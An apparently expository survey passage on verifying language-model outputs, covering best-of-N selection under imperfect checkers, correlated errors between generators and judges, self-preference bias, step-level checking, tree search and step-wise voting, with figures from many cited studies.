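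Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this reversal happens for scores on a continuous scale. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves. Right answers have the higher average, μc against μw, but wrong answers have the larger spread, σw against σc. With few candidates the averages decide which answer comes top, and selection helps. With many, the winner comes from the extreme end of a curve, and the wider curve reaches further. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

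N = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If right answers score one point higher on average, and the spread of scores is 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, that point comes at about 23 candidates. With more candidates, accuracy in this model eventually falls towards zero, even though the average right answer still outscores the average wrong one.

In practice, selecting by score sometimes works better than accept-or-reject decisions and sometimes worse. On the SWE-bench faults, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring fix beat every fixed acceptance threshold when there were two or more attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, a combined score from many checkers selected right answers 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts from language models. On graduate-level science questions, the same combined score was right only about 43% of the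 time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict per candidate.

### When answers are better or worse, not right or wrong

For an essay or a plan, the useful figure is the improvement in quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive a simple rule for this case, assuming that true quality and the checker's score both follow bell curves and have correlation ρ:

average gain = ρ × (average gain with a perfect checker)

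The proof splits each candidate's quality into a part that the checker's score predicts and a part unrelated to the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest score raises the first part and leaves the second at its average, so a checker whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality gives half the gain that a perfect checker would.

Suppose a model's essays have an average mark of 60, with a standard deviation of 10. If a perfect checker picks the best of 16 essays, the chosen essay's mark will average about 78. If the checker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true marks, the average will be 69, and with a correlation of 0.2 it will be about 63.5. The gains slow quickly as the number of essays grows. Going from 16 essays to 100 raises the average from 78 to 85 with the perfect checker, but from 69 to only 72.5 with a correlation of 0.5.

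More candidates can make up for a worse checker, but it takes many. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 31 candidates to match a perfect checker choosing from 4. To match a perfect checker choosing from N candidates, the number needed approaches N^(1/ρ²) for very large N, where ρ is the correlation. That is N⁴ when ρ is 0.5. The formula greatly overstates the number needed at ordinary sizes, giving 256 instead of 31 when N is 4.

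The rule predicts numbers poorly when scores do not follow bell curves. In Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect checker's result when choosing among 4,096 small programs. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 overall but achieved 74% of the perfect result with 32 candidates, because they were good at identifying the top ones. In every test, though, more accurate checkers gained more from extra candidates, as the rule predicts.

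### Why averages mislead

All the calculations so far give every task the same probability of success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so predictions based on the average success rate can be badly wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, coverage after ten attempts would be 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Iyengar calculates 61% from the success rates on individual problems. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so ten attempts at those rarely produce a correct solution.

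As the number of attempts N grows, the hardest tasks account for more of the remaining failures. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, so the average is 50%. If every task had a 50% success rate, ten attempts would all fail about one time in a thousand. With the even spread, the average probability that N attempts all fail is 1/(N + 1), so ten attempts still leave about 9% of tasks unsolved.

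This is why coverage keeps rising slowly over thousands of samples instead of quickly reaching its limit. Brown and colleagues found that a curve of this form often fits it well:

coverage = exp(c × N^b)

Here b and c are negative numbers fitted to the data. The two figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 27% with one attempt and 61% with ten, give b ≈ −0.42 and c ≈ −1.31. The curve predicts 83% with 100 attempts and 97% with 10,000, close to the measured 82.9% and 98.4%.

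Small models can gain a lot in coverage. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, but none of the Pythia models solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Accuracy after selection improves less than coverage does. On the MATH samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iyengar found that majority voting levelled off near 43%, while coverage reached 98%.

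The ceiling also has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. A checker that accepts 90% of correct proposals and 20% of wrong ones can raise the success rate to 97.6% on the easy tasks and 33.3% on the hard ones, for an average of 65.5%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 50% would give 81.8%. Hou's experiment shows a similar gap. With 10% of verdicts reversed, applying the formula to the average accuracy of 20.9% gives about 70%, but the measured accuracy was 53.1%.

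When tasks vary in difficulty, a candidate accepted after several rejections is also less likely to be right. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a candidate accepted on the first draw is right 82% of the time. This falls to 43% if the first acceptance comes on the third draw, and 34% if it comes on the fifth. The checker is the same each time, but repeated rejections are a sign that the task is hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where accepted answers were more often wrong when they took more attempts to get.

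### Dividing a fixed budget

Every checking call uses computation that could have produced another candidate. Emadi gives an invented example with a model that is right 20% of the time, has 12 units of computation, and uses one unit to generate each candidate. One checker uses 0.1 units per candidate and picks a right answer 65% of the time when there is one. A better checker uses 0.8 units per candidate and does so 95% of the time.

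| Checker | Candidates | Coverage | Submitted answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 89.3% | 58.0% |
| Better | 6 | 73.8% | 70.1% |

The better checker does better even with four fewer candidates. The weaker checker could not reach a 70% success rate with any number of candidates, because it would still miss 35% of the available right answers.

In real systems, nobody knows these rates in advance. Iyengar's SPLIT method estimates them from a small trial on tasks with known answers. It typically uses 32 attempts per task to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the checker errs, and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success of each possible plan and chooses the best one within the budget. A plan specifies which models to use, how many candidates to draw, and how much or how strictly to check.

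On tasks outside the trial, the best version of SPLIT in each setting came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan chosen in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell short of that plan by at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets did not cover even one answer from Llama-3-70B, so it submitted nothing. SPLIT instead drew three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems.

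On SWE-bench, the best strictness for the checker depended on the number of attempts. SPLIT used no checking for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This follows from the formula, since a strict checker raises the maximum success rate but needs more attempts to reach it. A fixed threshold of 50% lost 2.6 points on average, compared with 0.3 for SPLIT's best version.

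SPLIT's advantage over sensible simple rules is sometimes small. On programming problems with real tests, it beat the strongest-model rule by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. SPLIT also needs labelled tasks that resemble the ones it will face. When Iyengar used older software agents to predict the results of newer, stronger ones from small trials, the predictions were far too low. A curve like Brown and colleagues' was slightly more accurate at forecasting coverage alone.

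### How many candidates are worth drawing

Most of the benefit usually comes from the early candidates, even when generating more takes little compute. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers. In the median set, accuracy was within about three points of its best value by the tenth candidate. Individual questions differed greatly from this smooth average, with success rates ranging from 0 to 1.

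The answer changes when a wrong submission does more harm than no submission. Let v be the value of a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one, and c the cost of drawing and checking a candidate. Emadi shows that allowing one more draw after the first N changes the expected benefit by

(1 − s)^N × [v × tp − L × f(1 − p) − c]

The first factor is the probability that the loop reaches the extra draw. The bracket does not depend on N, so if all tasks are equally hard, either every draw is worth making or none is. If we ignore the computation used, drawing is worthwhile when L/v is below the odds at the ceiling, which are 10.5 to 1 in the worked example. That means a wrong answer must do less than 10.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Wrongly deleting a live database to free some disk space would far exceed that ratio, so such steps would require a checker with a much lower false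 acceptance rate.

Because tasks are not equally hard, there is usually a best number of attempts between none and unlimited. Stroebl and colleagues measured this number on HumanEval by giving one point for a correct program, nothing for no submission, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed the ordinary tests. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

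Their simplified model shows why. For Llama 3.1 8B, they describe 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the other 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. An attempt at an easy task therefore produces an accepted right program 87% of the time and an accepted wrong one about 3% of the time. On a hard task, the figures are 13% and 22%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, attempts are beneficial on average for easy tasks but harmful for hard ones.

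The first attempt gains 0.45 points on average because most tasks are easy. The second gains only 0.02, because the loop has already finished nearly all the easy tasks. The third loses 0.01, so the best limit is two attempts. If a wrong program loses twice as many points as a right one gains, the best limit is one attempt, and if it loses ten times as many, it is better not to try.

These limits come from small 2024 models working on short programs, and the exact values will not carry over to current systems. Stroebl and colleagues also found much higher limits for some models, particularly when the penalty was low. A limit still makes sense whenever most of the remaining unsolved tasks are ones where an accepted answer is likely to be wrong.

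Later work has tried to make the decision separately for each task. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. It recommends reporting results under "Jeopardy odds", where wrong answers lose points, alongside the usual scoring, which doesn't penalise them. DeepSeek's R1-32B and s1-32B looked similar with no threshold, but at a higher threshold R1-32B gained more from extra computation. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labelled answers. It fits two bell curves to the scores of the candidates so far, treats the higher-scoring curve as the right answers, and stops before wrong answers are likely to dominate the top scores.

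Stopping at the first accepted candidate saves the most computation, but it can lower accuracy if the system has a better way to choose among several accepted candidates. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a model wrote programs that had to reproduce a set of worked examples, with up to 16 attempts per task. Stopping at the first program that reproduced the examples saved 73% of the attempts but solved 56.0 tasks on average instead of 66.3, because that program was often wrong. Continuing until two programs reproduced the examples but made different predictions saved 38% of the attempts and still solved 66.3 tasks on average.

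Choosing the limit from test results takes more data than drawing the measured curve, because the curve's highest point may be highest by luck. With 100 questions, 64 answers to each, or 6,400 in all, are enough to draw the whole curve. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a standard method would need 192,000 answers to give 95% confidence that every point was accurate to within about three percentage points, while their own method needed 79,133.

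## When the checker shares the generator's mistakes

Suppose someone asks a model how many days there were in 1900. The model might make a random slip while adding up the lengths of the months and answer 355, which a second check will probably catch. But it might instead have learned the false rule that every fourth year is a leap year, and answer 366. The right answer is 365, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. When the same model checks its answer, it applies the same rule, gets 366 again and accepts. Drawing more candidates doesn't help either, since most of them will also be 366.

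The mix of the two kinds of error determines how much checking can achieve. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong, five through slips and five through false rules, and its own check catches 80% of the slips and none of the other errors. Six wrong answers pass the first check, one caused by a slip and five by false rules. If an answer has to pass two checks, 5.2 wrong answers get through on average, and no number of checks brings that below five. Testing the checker only on slips would give a false acceptance rate of 20%, when the true rate is 60%.

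### Models accept their own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical images. Six open models answered questions about the images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Each model also judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model wrote them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

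Hiding the answer did not solve the problem. When the models answered again without seeing their first attempt, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it for 79% of the wrong answers. The 71% false acceptance rate is not typical of all tasks, because these were small models on a hard kind of question, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images.

Researchers have also asked whether models favour an answer because it is their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several competing explanations for this "self-preference". A judge might recognise its own writing, prefer text it finds predictable, have written the better answer, or be unable to tell which answer is better.

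Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the last explanation accounts for most of the effect. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to prefer its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful answer to the same question. About 90% of the apparent self-preference remained. The other 10% was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a right one, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such excess on competition mathematics.

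The two studies may seem to conflict because they used different questions. Roytburg and colleagues used only questions that the judge had failed. In Jin and colleagues' test, the other models' errors included some on questions that the checker could answer, which are easier to reject. Much of the effect that Jin and colleagues found may therefore come from shared ignorance rather than favouritism. Either one leads a selection loop to submit a wrong answer, but hiding the author's name can fix only favouritism.

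### What a fresh context fixes

A model that can recognise a mistake can also miss it because of where it appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and rate them from 0 to 10. When the models rated fixes in a new context, 99% of the time they scored a fix that passed the project's tests above one that failed. This fell to 92% when they rated a fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when they wrote the fix and the rating in one reply. Ratings rose most for failing fixes. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and letting it reason for longer also made little difference.

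*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar blind spot, in which models corrected errors presented as someone else's but missed errors in their own output. They wrote far more words that signal a correction when the error was presented as someone else's. Inserting such a word, even just "But" or "However", after the models' own errors led them to correct more of these errors, so they were already capable of doing so.

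In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, a fresh session brought no clear benefit. One possible reason is that the errors came from separate sessions, as Song (2026) explains in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, so the session reviewing its own text had not made them. A fresh context is still the sensible default because it takes little effort, but it cannot help with the leap-year mistake, because the false rule is in the model and therefore present in every session.

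### Asking the same checker again

If a checker's verdicts vary, asking it several times and taking the majority amplifies whichever verdict it gives more often. A majority of many verdicts will nearly always reject a wrong candidate that the checker accepts 5% of the time, but will nearly always accept one that it accepts 75% of the time.

Iyengar derives the exact condition for when this does harm. Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false acceptance rates with one call, and tₖ and fₖ the rates when the majority of k calls decides. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) × t/f, so extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

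fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁

Voting lowers the ceiling only if it raises the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate. In one of Iyengar's examples, a single call accepts 60% of the wrong answers with probability 75% and the other 40% with probability 5%, which gives a false acceptance rate of 47%. Voting over many calls raises this to 60%. If the checker always accepts 90% of right answers and never accepts the other 10%, voting leaves the true acceptance rate at 90%, and the ceiling for a generator that is right 40% of the time falls from 56% to 50%. But if each right answer has a 60% chance of acceptance per call, voting raises the true acceptance rate to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

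Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, sending each judging call to one of eight language models at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 (a factor of about 1.05) and for right answers from 0.931 to 0.955 (a factor of about 1.03), so the ratio t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. For a model that is right 70% of the time, that would lower the ceiling from 81.1% to 80.7%. The result was the opposite on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

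| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling across tasks | about 72%, unchanged | 57% to 64% |
| Accuracy with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The extra calls did almost no harm on MATH-500, but they did not help either, because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the majority rejected many wrong answers that a single judge might have accepted. It is hard to predict which case a new task will resemble, but a small trial on questions with known answers would show it.

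Feeding the verdicts back to the generator also fails to correct most of these errors. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model revised its answer after each check. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and the checker accepted them. The loop corrected fewer than 6%.

### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Among the 17 models that Iyengar compared, the share of wrong programs that unit tests accepted ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The tests tended to accept a larger share of wrong programs from more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two rankings. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the false acceptances in their data to a subset of tasks with poor tests. A gap in a test is a systematic error too, because it lets through the same kind of wrong program every time.

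For checkers that give a score, the problem is largely calibration. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But the stronger model's right answers also scored higher. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the stronger model's errors, no more than chance would give. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold therefore needs to reset it after changing the generator. A loop that submits the highest-scoring candidate has no threshold to reset, and raising the scores of all the generator's candidates equally would not change which one it submits.

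Zhou and colleagues studied the generator, the checker and the problem together. They had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. Each factor affected a different part of the result:

- **Problem difficulty** mainly affected right answers, which checkers rejected more often on hard problems. A likely reason is that checkers often work out their own answer to compare, and on a hard problem their own answer is more likely to be wrong.
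- **Generator strength** mainly affected wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.
- **Checker strength** helped steadily on problems of medium difficulty. On hard ones it soon stopped helping.

The researchers compared generators only on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the stronger models were not just failing on harder problems. Their examples suggest that weak models contradict themselves, while strong models make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Some of the fall from 68% to 17% might have other causes, since the checker and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" leave no threshold to adjust. But nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern, including two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before judging.

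This makes checking more valuable for weaker generators. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but 2.5 points less accurate when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

### Using a different model as the checker

If a model is worst at detecting its own errors, another model should make a better checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off* supports this. Across its 37 models, checking raised accuracy least when a model judged itself, more when it judged others in its family, and most when it judged models from other families. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the checker accepted. Reasoning training reduced the gain from self-checking but increased the gain from checking other families. Qwen3 already checked its own work in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama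 3 and Qwen2.5, so the errors left in its final answers are ones that its own checking had missed.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Each checker's result for other families is an average over many generators, including weak ones whose errors are easier to catch. Those easier errors could account for part of the gain from changing families.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why using a different family can achieve little. If two checkers accept shares f₁ and f₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

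f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% will. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each checker's false acceptance rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%.

Those correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for same-family and different-family pairs of models. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than from its written reply. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to choose a checker by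 its measured error rate than by its developer. Both models judged fixed claims in this experiment, and they may share more errors when one judges the other's answers.

Adding more models runs into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

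At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Including weaker models probably also lowered the vote's score. Progress doesn't seem to be solving the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

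Mixing generators has a similar problem. A second generator adds coverage only if it does better on the tasks where the first keeps failing. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems correlated at 0.80, and that both models almost always failed on 38 of the 128 problems. Mixing them gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have gained if their failures had been independent. Among 500 real software faults, 26 were not fixed by any of the 175 agents that had attempted them.

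A second model can still help, particularly if it is strong. Song compared pairs of reviews of the same 150 errors planted in work by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. That would fit Jain's small test, where an outside checker helped only if it was at least as capable as the generator. Song's evidence is weak, because the raw output for the Claude reviews was not available and other runs of the same pairings found fewer errors. A different model also makes its own factual mistakes. Some of the outside reviewers' false alarms were claims that real features or tools did not exist.

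### Asking a different question

A check that does not use the leap-year rule would easily catch the leap-year mistake. 1 January 1900 was a Monday and 1 January 1901 was a Tuesday. The weekday moved on by one, so the year had 365 days (52 weeks and a day), not 366. The same model might well remember both weekdays, so asking it a different question can sometimes catch the mistake without using a different model.

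Jin and colleagues built a method for medical images on this idea. After accepting an answer, the model produces a rival by solving the question again without seeing the first answer. It then writes a neutral question about the smallest visible difference between the two. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side is darker. In a new context, the model answers that question from the image without seeing either diagnosis. In a final request, the model judges which diagnosis the recorded observation supports, and the original answer is kept only if the observation supports it over the rival. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. Such checks also reject some correct answers. An earlier version caught 24% of the false acceptances but overturned 12% of the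 correct ones.

Another approach is to ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite. If it agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum for how often two models share an error. But a model that has learned a false rule may apply it consistently, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, which produces no contradiction.

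Combining many checkers can help as well, though not on every task, as the combined score in Iyengar's data showed.

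## Checking each step of a long task

An agent that repairs a code repository or configures a server may take hundreds of steps, and one bad step can spoil everything after it. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
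| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model take on a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. *LongCoT* tests models on long chains of reasoning, using 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each step is manageable on its own, but a full solution has so many steps that the reasoning can take hundreds of thousands of tokens.

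The table assumes that any wrong step ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for many tasks. An agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and can try again. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, a 99% success rate per step effectively rises to 99.9%, and the agent finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time. But it can't retry after some mistakes, such as deleting a live database.

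### Checking steps or finished tasks

Whether a checker judges each step or only the finished task matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones, whether they are single steps or finished tasks. The model again gets each step right 99% of the time, and the software keeps drawing candidates until the checker accepts one.

| | Checking finished tasks | Checking each step |
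|---|---|---|
| Success over 100 steps | 72% | 80% |
| Success over 1,000 steps | 0.02% | 11% |
| Steps generated for a 100-step task | 219 | 112 |
| Checks for a 100-step task | 2.2 | 112 |

Checking only finished tasks wastes work, because one bad step in a 100-step task means discarding the 99 good ones. It also becomes impractical as tasks get longer, because almost every candidate the checker sees is wrong. When the checker reviews each step, a rejection means redoing only that step, and checking multiplies the odds of being correct at each of the 100 steps instead of once for the whole task. This takes about 50 times as many checks, though each is shorter.

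The assumption that the checker judges single steps and full logs equally well may be wrong. A single step is quicker to read, but its consequences are not visible yet, and many steps look harmless until something later depends on them.

### Searching over possible steps

Early methods for choosing steps borrowed from how chess programs search. The model proposes several next steps, rates the position each would lead to, and continues only from the promising ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) tested this with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier.

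A solution takes three steps, each of which combines two numbers into one. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The remaining steps are 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. A first step of 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so no later steps can lead to a solution.

The method repeats the same loop at each of the three steps:

1. For each partial solution, GPT-4 lists possible next operations.
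2. In separate requests, it rates whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times for each candidate.
3. The software keeps the five best partial solutions and drops the rest.

GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 puzzles when it wrote its reasoning straight through, and 74% with the search. Around 60% of the straight-through attempts failed at the first step. When GPT-4 made 100 complete attempts at each puzzle, at least one was right on only 49% of the puzzles, so even a perfect checker choosing among finished solutions would have solved fewer puzzles than the search did.

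The search took many model calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 partial solutions per puzzle with four calls each, or roughly 280 calls. The Game of 24 suits this method well because a model can judge a position with two or three numbers left by trying the few combinations that remain. Few real tasks have intermediate positions that are so easy to judge.

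*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to ordinary word problems. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and then cuts the pool back to its original size. Here each extension was one line of reasoning or of a Python program. OpenAI's Codex wrote the lines and, with a different prompt, answered a multiple-choice question about whether each new line was correct.

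The score for a line combined the probability that the generator gave to the line, P, with the probability that the checker gave to "correct", C:

score = √(P × C)

A line with a generator probability of 0.3 and a checker confidence of 0.9 scores 0.52, higher than the 0.49 for a line with a probability of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.4. The score of a partial solution is the product of its lines' scores. To maintain some variety, the software chose which partial solutions to keep at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen.

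On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 72.0% for a single program to 80.2% with the search. Using only one of the two probabilities gave 74.5% or 77.1%, depending on which, so both contributed. The gain was larger for longer solutions, as expected if errors compound from step to step.

| Steps in the solution | Without search | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 | 85.8% | 91.3% | 5.5 |
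| 7 to 9 | 74.8% | 82.6% | 7.8 |
| 9 or more | 72.9% | 82.6% | 9.8 |

A majority vote among complete programs did just as well, though, scoring 80.4% with 7,400 tokens per problem, while the search used 27,700. With Llama-2 13B, a version of the search that used fewer tokens beat the vote by 46.1% to 41.8%, with about the same number of tokens for each. On general-knowledge questions, which need only a few steps, the search did slightly worse than the vote.

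One of those questions shows a weakness of judging line by line. Asked whether the goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, the model reasoned that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek, so the answer is no. The checker gave these lines high scores, but the facts in them, though correct, were irrelevant. The expected answer was yes, because Freya was a goddess of both war and love.

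Newer reasoning models do some of this searching inside a single answer by trying an approach, finding a fault and starting again. Qwen3, for example, nearly always checks its own work, so an outside search can add less than it could with GPT-4 in 2023.

### How accurate the judge must be

A search relies on the checker far more than best-of-N does, because it uses the checker's scores to decide where to look next. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how good those scores have to be by comparing a tree search with taking the highest-scoring of five complete programs. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird question sets and Python programs for grade-school mathematics.

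The first experiments used an artificial checker that was given the right answer but reversed its score a set share of the time. When the scores were right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than best-of-five. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to do better than best-of-five, though it was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

One reason the threshold is so high is that the checker's errors compound too. Suppose a correct solution has to survive five rounds of pruning. If each round keeps it 80% of the time, it survives all five 33% of the time. At 90% per round, the figure is 59%, and at 98% it is 90%. In best-of-N, a correct solution has to survive only one choice. Keeping several branches reduces this effect, but each extra branch requires more model calls.

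Real checkers mostly fell short of the threshold. Chen and colleagues showed each checker a right and a wrong program and counted how often it gave the right one a higher score. GPT-4-Turbo did so 94% of the time on the mathematics problems but only 76% of the time on each set of queries. CodeLlama-13B did so 49% of the time on Bird, no better than chance. In half of the misjudged pairs that the researchers examined, it had given the higher score to a query that did not run.

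When the software rejected any program that failed to run and showed the checker the output of the rest, GPT-3.5's accuracy on Bird rose from 64% to 89%. The table gives the results with this improved checker and with a perfect one.

| Task | GPT-3.5's accuracy on pairs | Best of five | Tree search | Best of five, perfect checker | Tree search, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 90% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
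| Bird | 89% | 22.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics | 77% | 47.6% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Even with a checker that was about 90% accurate, the search brought no meaningful improvement on the database queries, and on Bird it took 263 seconds per question instead of 18. Its lead on mathematics could be chance, because the search was run on only 100 of the 500 problems. The only statistically reliable difference between the two methods in the table was on Spider with a perfect checker.

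The researchers also looked at 61 questions that best-of-five got right and tree search got wrong. In 35 of them, the checker scored a wrong program above a right one. Once a wrong beginning gets a high score, the search keeps building on it and hardly explores anything else. In the other 26, the search ended before it found a right program.

Their search judged steps only indirectly. Models had trouble rating half-written programs in preliminary tests, so the software had the generator finish each one several times and gave the checker the finished versions. Generating these extra versions is the main reason the search was slow.

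The 90% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a small generator and one kind of search. Later checkers are better but don't always reach 90%. The pairwise accuracies given earlier were 86% in *OpenDeepThink* and 78% for Kwok and colleagues, and partial solutions are probably harder to judge than the complete ones in those tests. But Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to a perfect checker's results on Blocksworld when the prompt set out what each action requires. Search is most likely to help on tasks like that, where explicit rules determine whether a step is valid.

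Search also requires that the model can back out of a branch. A model can simply abandon a line of algebra, but an agent that deletes a directory cannot return to the state before the deletion unless it was working on a copy.

### Voting until one answer leads

If the model can't judge steps reliably, the software can ask it for each step several times and use the most common answer, as majority voting does for whole answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this. For each step, MAKER collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, carries out that answer, and moves to the next step.

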